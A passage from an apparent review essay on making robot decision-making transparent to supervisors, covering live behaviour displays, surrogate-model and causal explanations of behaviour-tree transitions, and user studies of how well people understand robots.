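A highlighted drive shows which drive is in control, but not necessarily why. If Protect Motors lights up, the current through the motors has reached a threshold, which could mean that the robot is jammed or that it is climbing a steep slope. The feed includes sensor checks, and ABOD3 can display sensor information, but a view limited to the drives omits most of this detail.

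The name of a behaviour can also mislead a supervisor. Detect Human begins when a sensor picks up heat that could come from a person, before the robot has confirmed that anyone is there. An animal could also keep the sensor active, and Wortham and colleagues concede that the method is not very accurate. During a search of a collapsed building, a supervisor who saw "Detect Human" might believe the robot had found someone and send a rescue team to a warm pipe, even though the display correctly showed which behaviour was running.

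Some of the planner's memory is also hard to see. Instinct applies hysteresis to sensor readings, and it uses a different setting when it rechecks a sensor after an interruption by a higher-priority drive. The same reading could therefore release a drive on one occasion but not another.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson accept in *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016), the first published account of the experiments, that another kind of display might serve non-specialists better. They suggest generating explanations in ordinary language, if the plan contains enough information.

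### Would it help to show the margin?

A supervisor who can see which behaviour is in control may still not know how close another is to taking over. In the Sleep example, the highlighted drive is Roam at both 0:30 and 1:30, but between those times Sleep goes from being outranked to needing only a nearby obstacle to take over. Displaying the margin between the two would reveal this change.

For R5, showing only the gap in priority would not be enough. At 0:30, Sleep is 5 points behind Roam and rising by 10 a minute, so it will draw level in 30 seconds. But it will not take control then, because its releaser fails. A more useful display would show both the priority and the releaser, in a line such as "Sleep: outranks Roam, waiting for an obstacle". The supervisor could then predict that the robot would probably stop at the next wall.

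Other ways of changing priorities would make the gap harder to read. Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, describe a mechanism in which the behaviour with the highest activation wins. All behaviours share an increment *i* and a multiplier *μ*, which in their experiments was between 1 and 2. On each step, a behaviour's activation *R* changes as follows:

- If it is waiting, *R* rises by *i*.
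- If it is in control, *R* rises by *i* × *μ*.
- If it is urgent, *R* is multiplied by *μ*.
- If it has met its goal and a short extra period of activity has ended, *R* returns to its starting value.

The robot can switch behaviours even when the gap between their activations is wide, so a supervisor who treats a wide gap as a sign of stability can be wrong. With *i* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, a behaviour in control at 30 and another waiting at 20 will reach 45 and 30 after ten steps, widening the gap from 10 to 15. If the first behaviour then finishes, its activation drops and the second takes over, even though the gap was at its widest just before the switch. If the second behaviour instead becomes urgent at the start, its activation goes from 20 to 30 to 45 while the first's goes from 30 to 31.5 to 33, so the second takes over within two steps.

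The IvP Helm chooses among hundreds of headings, and the second-best is often only a degree or so from the best. The difference between their scores would nearly always be tiny, so a supervisor could not use it to anticipate a large turn. The display would have to compare the current choice with the best option that differs substantially from it, for example by at least 45 degrees.

That comparison would work well in the invented example with the approaching boat. The last column shows how far the best such heading, 60 degrees, falls short of the current heading, 0 degrees.

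| Distance to boat | Avoid's weight | Total for 0° | Total for 60° | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 0.30 | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| 105 m | 0.45 | 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| 95 m | 0.55 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 94 m | 0.56 | 100 | 100.4 | The vehicle turns |

The supervisor would see the margin shrink steadily, while the ordinary display would show nothing until the turn. If the gap between the vessels were closing at 2.5 metres a second, the first row would give the supervisor about ten seconds' warning of the turn. But a margin of 9.5 has no fixed meaning. It is not a probability or a time, and the boat might stop or turn away at 105 metres. In a busy harbour, the margin could stay near zero for an hour without a large turn, and the supervisor would probably learn to ignore it.

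I expect the idea to be most useful where the margin changes in a predictable direction, as with Sleep's rising priority or the clock in PeriodicSurface.

Much of what such a display would need already exists. According to the release notes for *Instinct Planner* (Wortham, 2016), version 1.1.1 can retrieve a drive's priority while the plan is running. ABOD3-AR prints priority numbers beside the drives, and uFunctionVis draws the scores that the helm combines. The published descriptions of ABOD3 and ABOD3-AR do not mention comparing the current drive with its nearest rival or estimating when control might change, though another team may have built these features.

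## Explaining each transition in words

A live display helps only people who can read it. A supervisor who had never seen the mission file could still learn the cause from a sentence such as "The vehicle is surfacing because its last position fix is 200 seconds old." Some researchers find such reasons by training a surrogate model, a simple model that reproduces the robot's choices. Others take them from the robot's control structure. Researchers disagree about whether a reason must come from the mechanism that produced the choice.

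### A surrogate model beside the vehicle

In 2022, Gavriilidis and colleagues designed an explanation system to work with any vehicle's control software. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a simple model is trained to imitate a more complex system. The simple model is a decision tree, a series of questions about the vehicle's data that ends in a prediction of its behaviour. Unlike a behaviour tree, it does not control the vehicle. The researchers report that the decision tree captured the main changes of behaviour in a simulated obstacle field, but they give no accuracy figures.

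Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, measured the accuracy on two uncrewed surface vehicles, in simulation and then on the Charles River in Boston. One vehicle, Heron, carried out the mission while the other, Philos, looked for obstacles and reported them to Heron. The researchers worked with SeeByte, a company that had developed control software for such vehicles. Their method has six steps:

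1. A listener program records messages from the vehicle's software. Ten simulated missions, lasting 22.5 minutes on average, produced 5,056 samples. Each sample contains five features and the vehicle's behaviour at that moment.
2. A decision tree learns to predict the behaviour from the five features.
3. During a mission, the tree predicts the current behaviour from the latest data.
4. The software calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and infers the cause from the most important ones.
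5. It stores the result as a concept set, a short record of the vessel, behaviour, cause and time.
6. A rule-based program turns the record into a grammatical sentence.

The features are whether a plan is ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective has stayed the same, and whether there is an obstacle. The six behaviours are waiting, transit, surveying, holding position, transit on a new route, and avoiding an obstacle. They do not include surfacing for a position fix, the example that motivated the 2022 design, so the 2023 results do not show whether the method could explain that behaviour.

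If Heron went around an obstacle, the concept set might contain "Heron", "transit", "obstacle found" and "10:42". The sentence might then read "At 10:42, Heron changed its route because of an obstacle."

For the fourth step, the software could list the questions on the tree's path to its prediction. A neural network has no such path, so Gavriilidis and colleagues also tried Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and work with any model. In an invented example, a model puts the probability of obstacle avoidance at 0.1 before it uses any features. The probability rises to 0.6 if the model uses only the obstacle feature, to 0.2 if it uses only the current objective, and to 0.9 if it uses both. The obstacle feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The objective adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it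 comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.8, and the software would give the obstacle as the main cause.

Shapley values describe the surrogate's prediction, though, not the vehicle's decision. They would be the same if the vehicle had turned for some other reason while an obstacle happened to be nearby.

### What limits the surrogate's accuracy

The decision tree had an accuracy of 0.898 on the simulated data, and a neural network 0.899. Gavriilidis and colleagues chose the tree because it was almost as accurate and people could inspect it. It also trained in 25 seconds, compared with 148 for the network.

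Such different models probably make almost the same number of mistakes because the data limit both. A classifier of this kind can give only one answer for each combination of feature values. If 100 samples have identical values, but the vehicle was in transit in 80 of them and surveying in 20, even the best classifier would get 20 wrong. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that more training data could improve accuracy, but more samples with the same five features would not solve this problem.

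They also attribute many of the errors to the surrogate's features, which probably did not capture some internal states of the vehicle's software. Sometimes the type of progress did not match the behaviour. At other times the vehicle had found an obstacle and started to replan but still carried on with its objective, and none of the five features showed this.

Gavriilidis and colleagues publish one false explanation, from a mission in which a vehicle travelled to a survey area, avoided an obstacle on the way and began its survey. Just after that, the surrogate predicted the wrong behaviour, and the software produced a sentence to match. They trace the mistake to the type of progress, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction entirely to the current objective. Someone using the Shapley values to find the fault would have looked at the wrong feature.

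In the river trial, the surrogate's accuracy rose to 99 per cent on 1,331 samples. This shows that a model trained in simulation can work on real vehicles, but the trial was probably easier because it did not include holding position, one of the behaviours the surrogate had confused in simulation. In all the remaining errors, the surrogate confused surveying and transit, again probably because of a missing state.

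Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the sentences only informally and left a formal user study for later. Their accuracy figures cover only the name of the behaviour, which the listener program could already record from the vehicle's messages, at least for training. The surrogate therefore mainly contributes the cause, whose accuracy they did not measure.

### Accuracy at the transitions

Accuracy per sample differs from accuracy per transition. A vehicle may survey for ten minutes and produce hundreds of nearly identical samples that are easy to classify. The supervisor mostly needs an explanation when the behaviour changes, and very few samples fall at those moments.

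An accuracy of 99 per cent leaves about 13 errors in 1,331 samples, enough to misreport every transition in a mission with ten. Whether that happens depends on where the errors fall. Here are three invented patterns for such a mission, each with 13 errors.

| Where the errors fall | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|
| In the first one or two samples after each transition | All ten transitions, slightly late |
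| In one short survey of 13 samples, reported as transit | Eight transitions, with no sign of the survey |
| In 13 separate samples, each in the middle of a behaviour | All ten transitions and 26 false ones |

The first pattern would be harmless if the software later corrected its explanations, since the simulations produced about 22 samples a minute and a delay of two samples would be around five seconds. But if the software wrote each explanation from the first sample after a transition and never revised it, all ten explanations would be wrong.

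Some errors in the river results may have occurred near transitions, because Gavriilidis and colleagues say that the type of progress did not fully indicate the change between surveying and transit. However, they present the errors as counts for each pair of behaviours, which do not show when they occurred.

A test at the transitions would compare the explanations with the vehicle's own log and measure:

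- the share of real transitions that the software reported with the correct behaviour;
- the delay before each report;
- the number of reported transitions that never happened;
- the share of reports that gave the correct cause.

The last measure is the hardest because the testers need to know the true cause. In simulation they could control it, for example by running the same mission twice and changing only why the vehicle returns: once because it has finished its survey, and once because it has been recalled. If the software gave the same reason both times, at least one explanation would be wrong, even if both named every behaviour correctly.

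### Answers from the robot's behaviour tree

A behaviour tree already records what each of a robot's actions is for. In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) wrote algorithms that use this structure to explain the robot's actions. Their main example is a one-armed mobile robot that collects parts for a gearbox. They divide its task into an overall goal, subgoals, steps and actions, and leave out nodes that only repeat a name or handle retries.

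| Question | Where the software finds the answer |
|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The name of the node that is running |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above it with a different name |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest subtree above it |
| What is your goal? | The root of the tree |
| How do you achieve it? | The named steps below the goal or subgoal |

Han and colleagues also changed the tree itself by letting condition nodes return "running" while a check is in progress. They did this because a real robot can take a while to check a condition, such as whether it can reach a screw.

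While the robot is scanning its surroundings, the "why" algorithm produces "I scan scene for collision avoidance in order to insert large gear." Another algorithm explains failures. If the robot cannot see the chuck, the part of the machine that holds the gear, this algorithm searches the tree for the failed node and produces "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed." On a later attempt, the explanation also includes the number of retries.

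These answers come from the tree that controls the robot, so they can only give purposes that the tree contains. They can still be unhelpful. In a second example, the action and the subgoal have almost the same name, so a simulated taxi answers that it is dropping off its passenger in order to drop off its passenger.

The taxi also takes a detour of three extra steps to avoid a toll. Asked why it is moving right, it answers that it is navigating to the passenger, which is true but would also be true on the shorter route. It takes the detour because the penalty for a toll is greater than the penalty for three steps, but the tree contains only the chosen moves, not the penalties. Han and colleagues suggest displaying the person's expected route beside the taxi's actual one and highlighting the differences, which would show where the taxi departs from the expected route but not why.

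The algorithm's answer would be just as incomplete for the underwater survey mission, where the purpose of surfacing does not explain its timing.

Han and colleagues chose their questions by analysis and left open what people would ask. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) has since presented a dataset of questions people would ask. They ask most often about details of what the robot did, such as which objects it used, and next most often about its abilities. Questions beginning with "why" are also frequent. One participant asked why the robot had put some tools where it did, so as to be able to find them next time. An answer that gave only the purpose, such as tidying up, would not help that person predict where the robot would put them.

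### Why this and not that

"Why did the vehicle surface?" often means "Why did it surface instead of continuing?" In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) write such questions as *why*(*A*, *B*), where *A* is what happened and *B* is the alternative. Each answer gives a reason for *A* and a counterfactual, which is a change that would have led to *B*.

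The software finds both by building a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. For each node of the behaviour tree, the model has one variable for whether the node ran and another for its result. Action nodes have a third variable for the action they chose. The tree's rules for sequences and fallbacks determine how these variables affect one another. The designer adds variables for the robot and its surroundings, and lists which of them each node reads and changes.

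The software then changes one variable at a time, recalculates everything that depends on it and checks whether the alternative would have happened. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

Suppose the survey is complete, the vehicle is on its way to the waypoint, and 200 seconds have just passed since its last fix. The vehicle starts to climb, and the supervisor asks why it is not continuing its transit. Here *A* is "transit did not run" and *B* is "transit ran". The tree tests three facts about the vehicle, and the software tries changing each one.

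| Change | What the vehicle would do | Would transit run? |
|---|---|---|
| The survey is not complete | Survey the area | No |
| The clock is under 200 seconds | Continue to the waypoint | Yes |
| The vehicle is at the waypoint | Surface for a fix | No |

Only the second change works, so the explanation would be "The vehicle stopped its transit because the clock had reached 200 seconds. If the clock had been under 200 seconds, the transit would have continued." This gives the supervisor the rule as well as the cause. The full search would also find reasons inside the tree, for example that the surfacing action had not yet succeeded. These are correct but less useful to someone who does not know the tree.

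The software can use the same model to answer a supervisor's "what if" question, such as what would have happened if the survey had been unfinished when the clock reached 200. It changes that one fact and recalculates the tree from the top. The survey branch comes first and returns "running", so the tree never reaches the position branch. The vehicle would have continued its survey without surfacing.

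A surrogate could answer this question too, but its answer would depend on the missions in its training data. If every survey in those missions had taken less than 200 seconds, the surrogate would have no example of an overdue clock during a survey and might well predict that the vehicle would surface.

Love and colleagues also keep a log of every node that ran and every value that changed, so people can ask follow-up questions about earlier moments. A supervisor could ask why the clock had reached 200 and trace the cause back to the last fix.

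They tested the method by changing one starting value in a simulation, finding the first difference in the robot's behaviour and asking the software to explain it. A test succeeded if the explanations included the changed value. In 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, 687 changes affected the robot's behaviour, and the software found the cause every time in less than half a second. In a larger simulation, a robot gave memory exercises to a person, using a tree with 33 nodes and 26 variables for the robot and the person. The software found the cause in all 196 runs where the behaviour changed, in about half a second on average.

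The perfect score is less surprising given that the software checks every possible single change and that Love and colleagues had given it the same causal rules that ran the simulation. The test shows that the program works when its causal model is correct, but not that a designer could write a correct model for a real vehicle.

The software can also return too many explanations. In the memory exercise it found almost ten on average and as many as 37 in some runs. All of them met the formal definition, but a supervisor would need only one or two. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the results, for example by how likely each alternative situation is, and leave user studies to future work.

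The method assumes that the robot and its surroundings are deterministic, so noisy sensors and actions that sometimes fail are a problem. It covers only sequences and fallbacks so far. A tree with the 600-second limit on surfacing would need a decorator, which the software cannot yet handle.

### When a language model writes the sentence

Language models can put an explanation into natural English and answer follow-up questions, but they can also add causes that are not there. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, tried to prevent this by giving a language model the path through a surrogate decision tree. Their simulation has 20 rooms, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who rescues victims. Under one strategy, these software agents explore every room before going back for the rubble and victims. Under another, they deal with each as soon as they find it.

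Some moves fit both strategies. In 20 such cases where the agents were exploring, the model identified the strategy 90 per cent of the time when it had the path. It never did so when it had only examples of the agents' past moves, or no information about how they behaved. It assumed that they would deal with rubble at once, which was sensible but wrong. A language model explaining an underwater vehicle's behaviour could make the same kind of mistake, such as assuming that the vehicle surfaced because of a fault.

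Explanations were also less likely to contain false statements when the model had the path. Depending on the situation, 0 to 15 per cent contained one, compared with 12 to 60 per cent when the model had no information about the agents' behaviour.

When the agents followed a fixed route and ignored everything else, the model correctly predicted their next move from their past moves in roughly six cases out of ten, but it never identified the reason for the move. Readers may not notice such errors. In a user study, half of the explanations based on past moves contained something false, but this did not significantly affect which explanations people preferred.

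Love and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace their causal search. They gave two models the behaviour tree, the causal information and the full log from the memory exercise. Only 6 to 53 per cent of the explanations included the true cause, depending on the model and the instructions. With the simpler instructions, the smaller model named at least one nonexistent variable in 188 of its 190 explanations.

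Both models were small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card, and each had to produce the whole answer from one prompt. Larger models would probably do better, and Love and colleagues accept that splitting the work into steps might help. But the comparison shows that a model with access to the right information can still identify the wrong cause.

They suggest a more limited role, in which the language model translates the supervisor's question into a formal query and puts the answer into words, while the causal search finds the reason. Mistakes could still occur in translation. "Why did you stop?" could be about why the transit ended or why the vehicle wasn't moving at the surface, and the software might give a correct answer to the wrong question. Showing the original reason next to the model's sentence would be safest, because a supervisor could compare them.

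Vehicle operators may see more written explanations of this kind. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues compare styles of explanation and train language models to write updates during missions. But if the surrogate gives a wrong cause, better wording would not correct it and might make it more convincing.

### Must the reason come from the mechanism?

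An explanation is faithful if it gives the reason that actually led to the choice. Love and colleagues argue that explanations of robots need to be faithful, and they criticise surrogates because these can present a correlation as a cause.

Suppose a vehicle always surfaces 200 seconds after a dive, but the surrogate receives the vehicle's location and not its clock. In every training mission, the vehicle starts from the same pier and travels at 1.5 metres per second, so it surfaces after 300 metres. The surrogate learns that the vehicle surfaces 300 metres from the pier. It predicts every surfacing in those missions correctly, but its explanation is wrong. On a mission at 1 metre per second, the vehicle would surface after only 200 metres, and a supervisor who had believed the earlier explanations might think something had gone wrong.

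The case for surrogates is mainly practical. Gavriilidis and colleagues point out that companies continually add behaviours and states to their software, so a custom explanation program would need constant updates. A surrogate can also run separately, without disrupting the vehicle's control system. They want surrogates to work for people without a deep understanding of the software, which would include customers of a company that keeps its code secret.

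| | Surrogate model | Tree hierarchy | Causal model of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reason | Patterns in recorded missions | The names and order of the nodes | The tree and the designer's causal information |
| Access required | Status messages, including the behaviour | The running tree | The tree, its nodes and a detailed log |
| Work after a software update | Record new missions and retrain | Check the names | Rebuild the model and check the causal information |
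| Typical mistake | A correlation presented as a cause | A purpose presented as a cause | A cause that the designer left out |

A surrogate is not necessarily easier to update. If a company changed the surfacing interval from 200 to 300 seconds, a surrogate would keep using the old interval until somebody recorded new missions and retrained it. Retraining takes seconds, but somebody first has to know about the change. Explanations from the tree would include the new setting as soon as the company installed it.

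The surrogate also needed more access to the software's internal workings than its general design suggests. Gavriilidis and colleagues interviewed an expert at SeeByte in depth about how the software chooses behaviours, and based their list of relevant states on that interview. They attribute most of the remaining errors to missing internal states, so making the surrogate more accurate would require still more access. The obvious remedy is for the company to publish those states.

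Explanations from the mechanism can be wrong too. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are only as good as the causal information. If the designer forgot to record that surfacing restarts the clock, their software could not connect the two and would answer a question about the clock incompletely. However, a designer can find and correct a missing link by comparing the model with the code, whereas a surrogate's mistaken correlation may go unnoticed until a mission in which it does not hold.

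Companies could publish a short reason code with every transition, such as "clock expired" or "operator command", so that supervisors would know the actual trigger without seeing the source code. A surrogate would still be useful for older vehicles whose software nobody can change, as long as the display labelled the surrogate's reasons as inferred.

A robot can explain its decisions in words without using a behaviour tree. *WHY* (2017) describes explanations for a robot navigator whose decisions come from modules called Advisors. One Advisor favours moves towards the target, for example, and another favours moves away from obstacles. The software builds its explanation from the comments of the Advisors responsible for the choice.

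A similar method could explain the compromises the IvP Helm makes between behaviours. In the earlier invented example, the vehicle turns 60 degrees when another boat comes within 94 metres. The helm has both behaviours' scores and weights, so a program could recalculate the totals with the boat slightly further away. It could then report that the vehicle turned because of the boat, and would have held its course if the boat had been 95 metres away. A surrogate that predicts only the name of the current behaviour would have no transition to explain, because both behaviours were active before and after the turn.

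## Whether people understand the robot better

Researchers have tested whether displays and explanations help people understand a robot, but they have measured different things. Some ask people to describe the robot or answer questions about it, then mark the answers. Others ask people how well they think they understand it. A supervisor deciding whether to recall a robot also needs to predict what it will do next, and there is much less evidence on whether displays and explanations help with that.

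### Describing R5

R5 is the small search robot whose live display highlights its drives as they take control. In the first test of the display, Wortham and colleagues showed 45 people a five-minute online video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the display, without explanation. The other 22 saw only the robot. Everyone then answered open questions, such as what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher gave each answer 0 points if it was wrong or missing, 1 if it was partly right and 2 if it was right. Three answers counted towards the total score, so the maximum was 6.

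People who saw the display averaged 3.39, and the others averaged 1.86 (p = 0.0065). If the display made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

The second test took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. Over three days, the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. The 27 people who saw the display averaged 3.52, and the 28 who did not averaged 1.89 (p = 0.0013). The published scale is again 0 to 6, but a fourth question counted this time, which should have raised the maximum to 8. The scores from the two tests may therefore not be directly comparable, but the display group did better in both.

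The display's labels may account for some of the improvement. One drive on the screen is called Detect Human, which is almost the answer to the question about the robot's task. A viewer could score points by reading that label once and ignoring the highlighting. Separating the two effects would have required a third group with a printed list of the drives and no live display.

Another weakness is that only one researcher marked the answers. The researcher didn't know which group each person was in, which guards against favouritism, but without a second marker there is no way to tell how much the scores depend on one person's judgement. An answer that named a drive could also have revealed its group. People were not assigned to groups at random either. The researchers matched the online groups on characteristics such as gender and programming experience, while at the science centre a visitor's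 group depended on when they came.

Many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. Participants with science or engineering degrees suggested it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or trying to identify a picture on the wall. Wortham and colleagues think people without an accurate mental model come up with a plausible explanation based on the robot's surroundings and what they already know about robots.

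The Sleep drive was especially hard to recognise, although the display highlighted it every time R5 shut down. When asked in the online questionnaire why the robot stopped every so often, only one person who had seen the display mentioned sleeping. Others thought the question was about the short pauses in which R5 scans for obstacles, so the researchers left the question out of the scores. For the science centre, they reworded it to mention the lights going out, and six people answered correctly.

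Wortham and Rogers found a significant improvement in understanding when R5 said aloud which behaviour it had chosen, comparable with the earlier results for the display. Speech had no significant effect on people's emotional response to the robot. The researchers describe these experiments as initial.

The participants in the display experiments were untrained members of the public who had no task to perform with the robot. This suited Wortham and colleagues' aim of helping people who meet a robot unexpectedly. A trained supervisor would already know that R5 looks for people, and so might learn less from the same display.

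### Watching the design or building with it

In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2021) compared a live display with a more active way of learning. They designed a behaviour-based control system called FAMILIAR to be easy for non-experts to follow. Each behaviour has preconditions, such as "a person is visible", and may also have to wait for other behaviours to finish. The robot runs one behaviour at a time so that users have only one to follow.

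The 81 participants had 30 minutes to teach a robot the names of three areas in an apartment, using an online simulation. To teach it the kitchen, for example, a participant moved an on-screen figure close enough for the robot to detect, typed a command, led the robot to the kitchen and told it that they had arrived.

Everyone first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the robot worked, and everyone had a diagram of its behaviours on the screen. The researchers then varied two things, which made four groups of about 20:

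- Half the participants saw a live version of the diagram. Preconditions turned green when they held and red when they did not, and the current behaviour grew larger.
- Half the participants built the robot's behaviours themselves before the task, by following a tutorial in a visual editor. The others watched a video of the finished result.

After the task, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked. Hindemith and colleagues had expected both methods to improve people's knowledge. In their summary of the results, they report that building the behaviours improved it but do not mention an improvement from the live diagram.

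The comparison groups differed, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with R5's. R5's comparison group saw no diagram, whereas FAMILIAR's saw the same diagram without the live colours, after a video that contained all the answers. If most of the benefit comes from learning which behaviours exist and what triggers them, both results make sense. The live colours would then improve scores little on a test taken afterwards, though they might still help someone follow the robot while it is working.

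People who knew more about the control system were also significantly better at completing the task. The knowledge test came after the task, so this doesn't establish that understanding improves performance. Participants who succeeded may have learned more because they saw the robot go through every step. A test before the task would have helped to show whether the understanding came before the success.

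*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Göpfert and colleagues, 2021), a separate online study, also found that explaining technical concepts can improve people's mental models. The practical lesson for training supervisors may be that building a small mission in an editor before supervising a real one teaches them more than watching somebody else's mission, although a trainer would have to find time for it.

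### Feeling that one understands

The R5 questionnaires also asked people whether they understood what the robot was trying to do, though people can misjudge their own understanding. Online, 74 per cent of those who saw the display said yes, compared with 68 per cent of those who did not, which is not a significant difference. The display had improved the online participants' answers without making them feel much better informed. At the science centre, 89 per cent said yes with the display and 50 per cent without it (p = 0.0011).

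Participants in both experiments were overconfident. Two-thirds of the online viewers without the display believed that they understood the robot's objective, but the group as a whole earned less than a third of the available points. At the science centre, nearly nine in ten of those with the display believed that they understood the objective, but that group's average score was well below the maximum.

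In the online experiment, 65 per cent of those who saw the display said that the robot was "thinking", compared with 36 per cent of those who did not (p = 0.050). Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the display revealed an ordinary program. They suggest that participants assumed moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. At the science centre the figures were 56 and 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly differed in either experiment.

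It is unclear whether this matters to a supervisor. Hindemith and colleagues report that seeing the robot as humanlike may have made people less successful at their task. But a person who says a robot is thinking may mean only that its program is busy.

The clearest evidence that how well people feel they understand a robot can differ from their measured understanding comes from a five-week study in a hospital rehabilitation unit. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants there. A robot patrolled the patients' rooms day and night and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

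Staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot before and after a tutorial, and then once a week. Each question had five options, and staff also rated how sure they were of their answer. The researchers scored both the answers and the confidence ratings from 0 to 1. They separated the questions staff had been given enough information to answer from the rest. For example, the tutorial covered what happens when someone accepts an alert, but not how the robot recognises a closed door. Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial.

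| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the tutorial: correct answers | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Topics in the tutorial: felt understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Other topics: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Other topics: felt understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial more than doubled how well staff felt they understood topics it had not covered, while the small rise in their correct answers on those topics was not significant. Guessing at random among five options would score 0.20 on average.

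Using the robot had a similar effect. The more hours staff had spent logged in to the app, the surer they were of their answers, even on topics they had no way to learn about. On those topics, staff with more hours tended to give fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues think the robot worked in ways staff did not intuitively expect, and that nothing corrected their guesses. Many staff who were moderately sure of an answer also said they had guessed it.

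The correlation is less certain than it looks because it is based on 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, and answers from the same person are likely to be similar. Logged-in hours are also a rough measure of use. Staff who had worked with the robot for at least a month were also more confident than those who had worked with it for up to a week, but the differences were not significant.

A supervisor of underwater vehicles could easily develop the same false confidence. After fifty missions, the supervisor would feel familiar with how a vehicle surfaces, but the position reports would never have shown that it dives again after 600 seconds without a satellite fix. If the supervisor assumed that every dive followed a successful fix, the vehicle's ordinary behaviour would seem to confirm this.

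Ratings also need careful interpretation when researchers compare ways of writing missions. In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, Swaib, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on how well end users could specify robot missions in each form. Participants rated the two almost equally for comprehension, both above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. The researchers conclude that end users need basic training in both forms, as well as in programming and robotics.

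Iovino and colleagues expected operators to need more training to follow a behaviour tree than a state machine. The usability ratings support this slightly, but the comprehension ratings do not. Neither set of ratings measures whether people could read a mission correctly. Hindemith and colleagues, citing an earlier study of their own, write that people without a technical background find state machines incomprehensible. The two findings are compatible if people overestimate how well they understand state machines, but the studies also used different tasks and different kinds of participant. A person who has just written a mission is also better placed to understand it than a supervisor reading someone else's.

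The form of an explanation may matter as well. Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested explanations of an underwater vehicle's behaviour in an online study with operators and concluded that it was best to give several possible reasons in few words. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, short explanations in real time received the highest transparency score, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan.

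A brief list of possible causes for a vehicle surfacing might read "position fix due, operator command or fault". This would stop a novice from settling on the first cause that came to mind, but the supervisor would still need to know which of the three applied. If the vehicle's software has recorded the actual cause, giving only that cause would be more useful than the list.

### Working with a tree that software suggested

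A person can get good results from a behaviour tree without understanding it, so a good task score doesn't show that they understand it. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, tested BETR-GUI, an editor for building trees with an AI assistant. The assistant combines a language model, a planner and two methods that search for improvements by trial and error. It suggests a tree, and the user can accept it, edit it or run it in a simulation.

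Sixty people, mostly engineering and computer science students and software developers, had 15 minutes for each of three tasks, such as sorting rubbish into bins. They did one task with the full assistant, one with no assistant and one with part of the assistant removed. Trees scored higher if they achieved the goal quickly and were small and orderly. On the published scale, 0 is the score of a tiny tree that fails at once, and 100 is the best score any participant achieved.

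| Who built the tree | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person with the full assistant | 91 |
| Assistant alone, after a person had set the goal | 88 |
| Person with the assistant but no planner | 43 |
| Person with the assistant but no language model | 40 |
| Person with no assistant | 30 |

People scored about 61 points more with the full assistant than without it. But the assistant scored 88 with nobody editing its trees, so someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have got most of the gain. People's editing added about three points, a statistically significant difference. Styrud and colleagues take this as evidence that people still have an important part in designing trees, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood the trees they were editing.

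Their comments suggest that many had difficulty. One wrote that it was hard to grasp how behaviour trees work, and another that it took a while to understand fallbacks. People who already knew behaviour trees got higher scores and found every version of the editor easier to use.

Some participants also rejected correct suggestions. The editor showed whether the suggested tree achieved the goal, but some people thought they could do better, built their own tree and failed to solve the task. Others lost trust after a bad suggestion and stopped using the assistant. People rated the two versions without a planner or a language model as less usable than the editor with no assistant, even though they scored slightly higher with them. Neither difference was significant.

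The researchers could have tested whether people understood the trees by showing them a finished tree and asking what the robot would do if, for example, someone moved a cube halfway through the task. This kind of question would also suit a planner who has to approve a mission written by a language model.

### Predicting the next transition

The R5 questions were about what the robot was doing and why, so a viewer could answer them all correctly and still wrongly predict what the robot would do next. In the earlier example with invented priorities, R5 backs away from a wall at 1:48. If it reached another wall at 2:10 with nobody nearby, Sleep's priority would have risen to almost 22, above Emergency Avoid's 20, so the robot would shut down. A viewer who knew the purpose of all six drives would probably expect it to back away again.

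The hospital questionnaire came closer to testing prediction, because one question asked what the robot would do after raising a closed-door alarm. The options included staying by the door, continuing its patrol, and leaving and then avoiding that room until someone had dealt with the alarm. But this question tested whether staff knew a general rule, not whether they could predict a transition at a particular moment in a patrol. Gebellí and colleagues also report its results only combined with those of other questions.

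A direct test could use recordings of simulated missions. The researchers would pause each recording at chosen moments and ask participants which behaviour would be in control 30 seconds later. They would assign participants at random to one of five groups:

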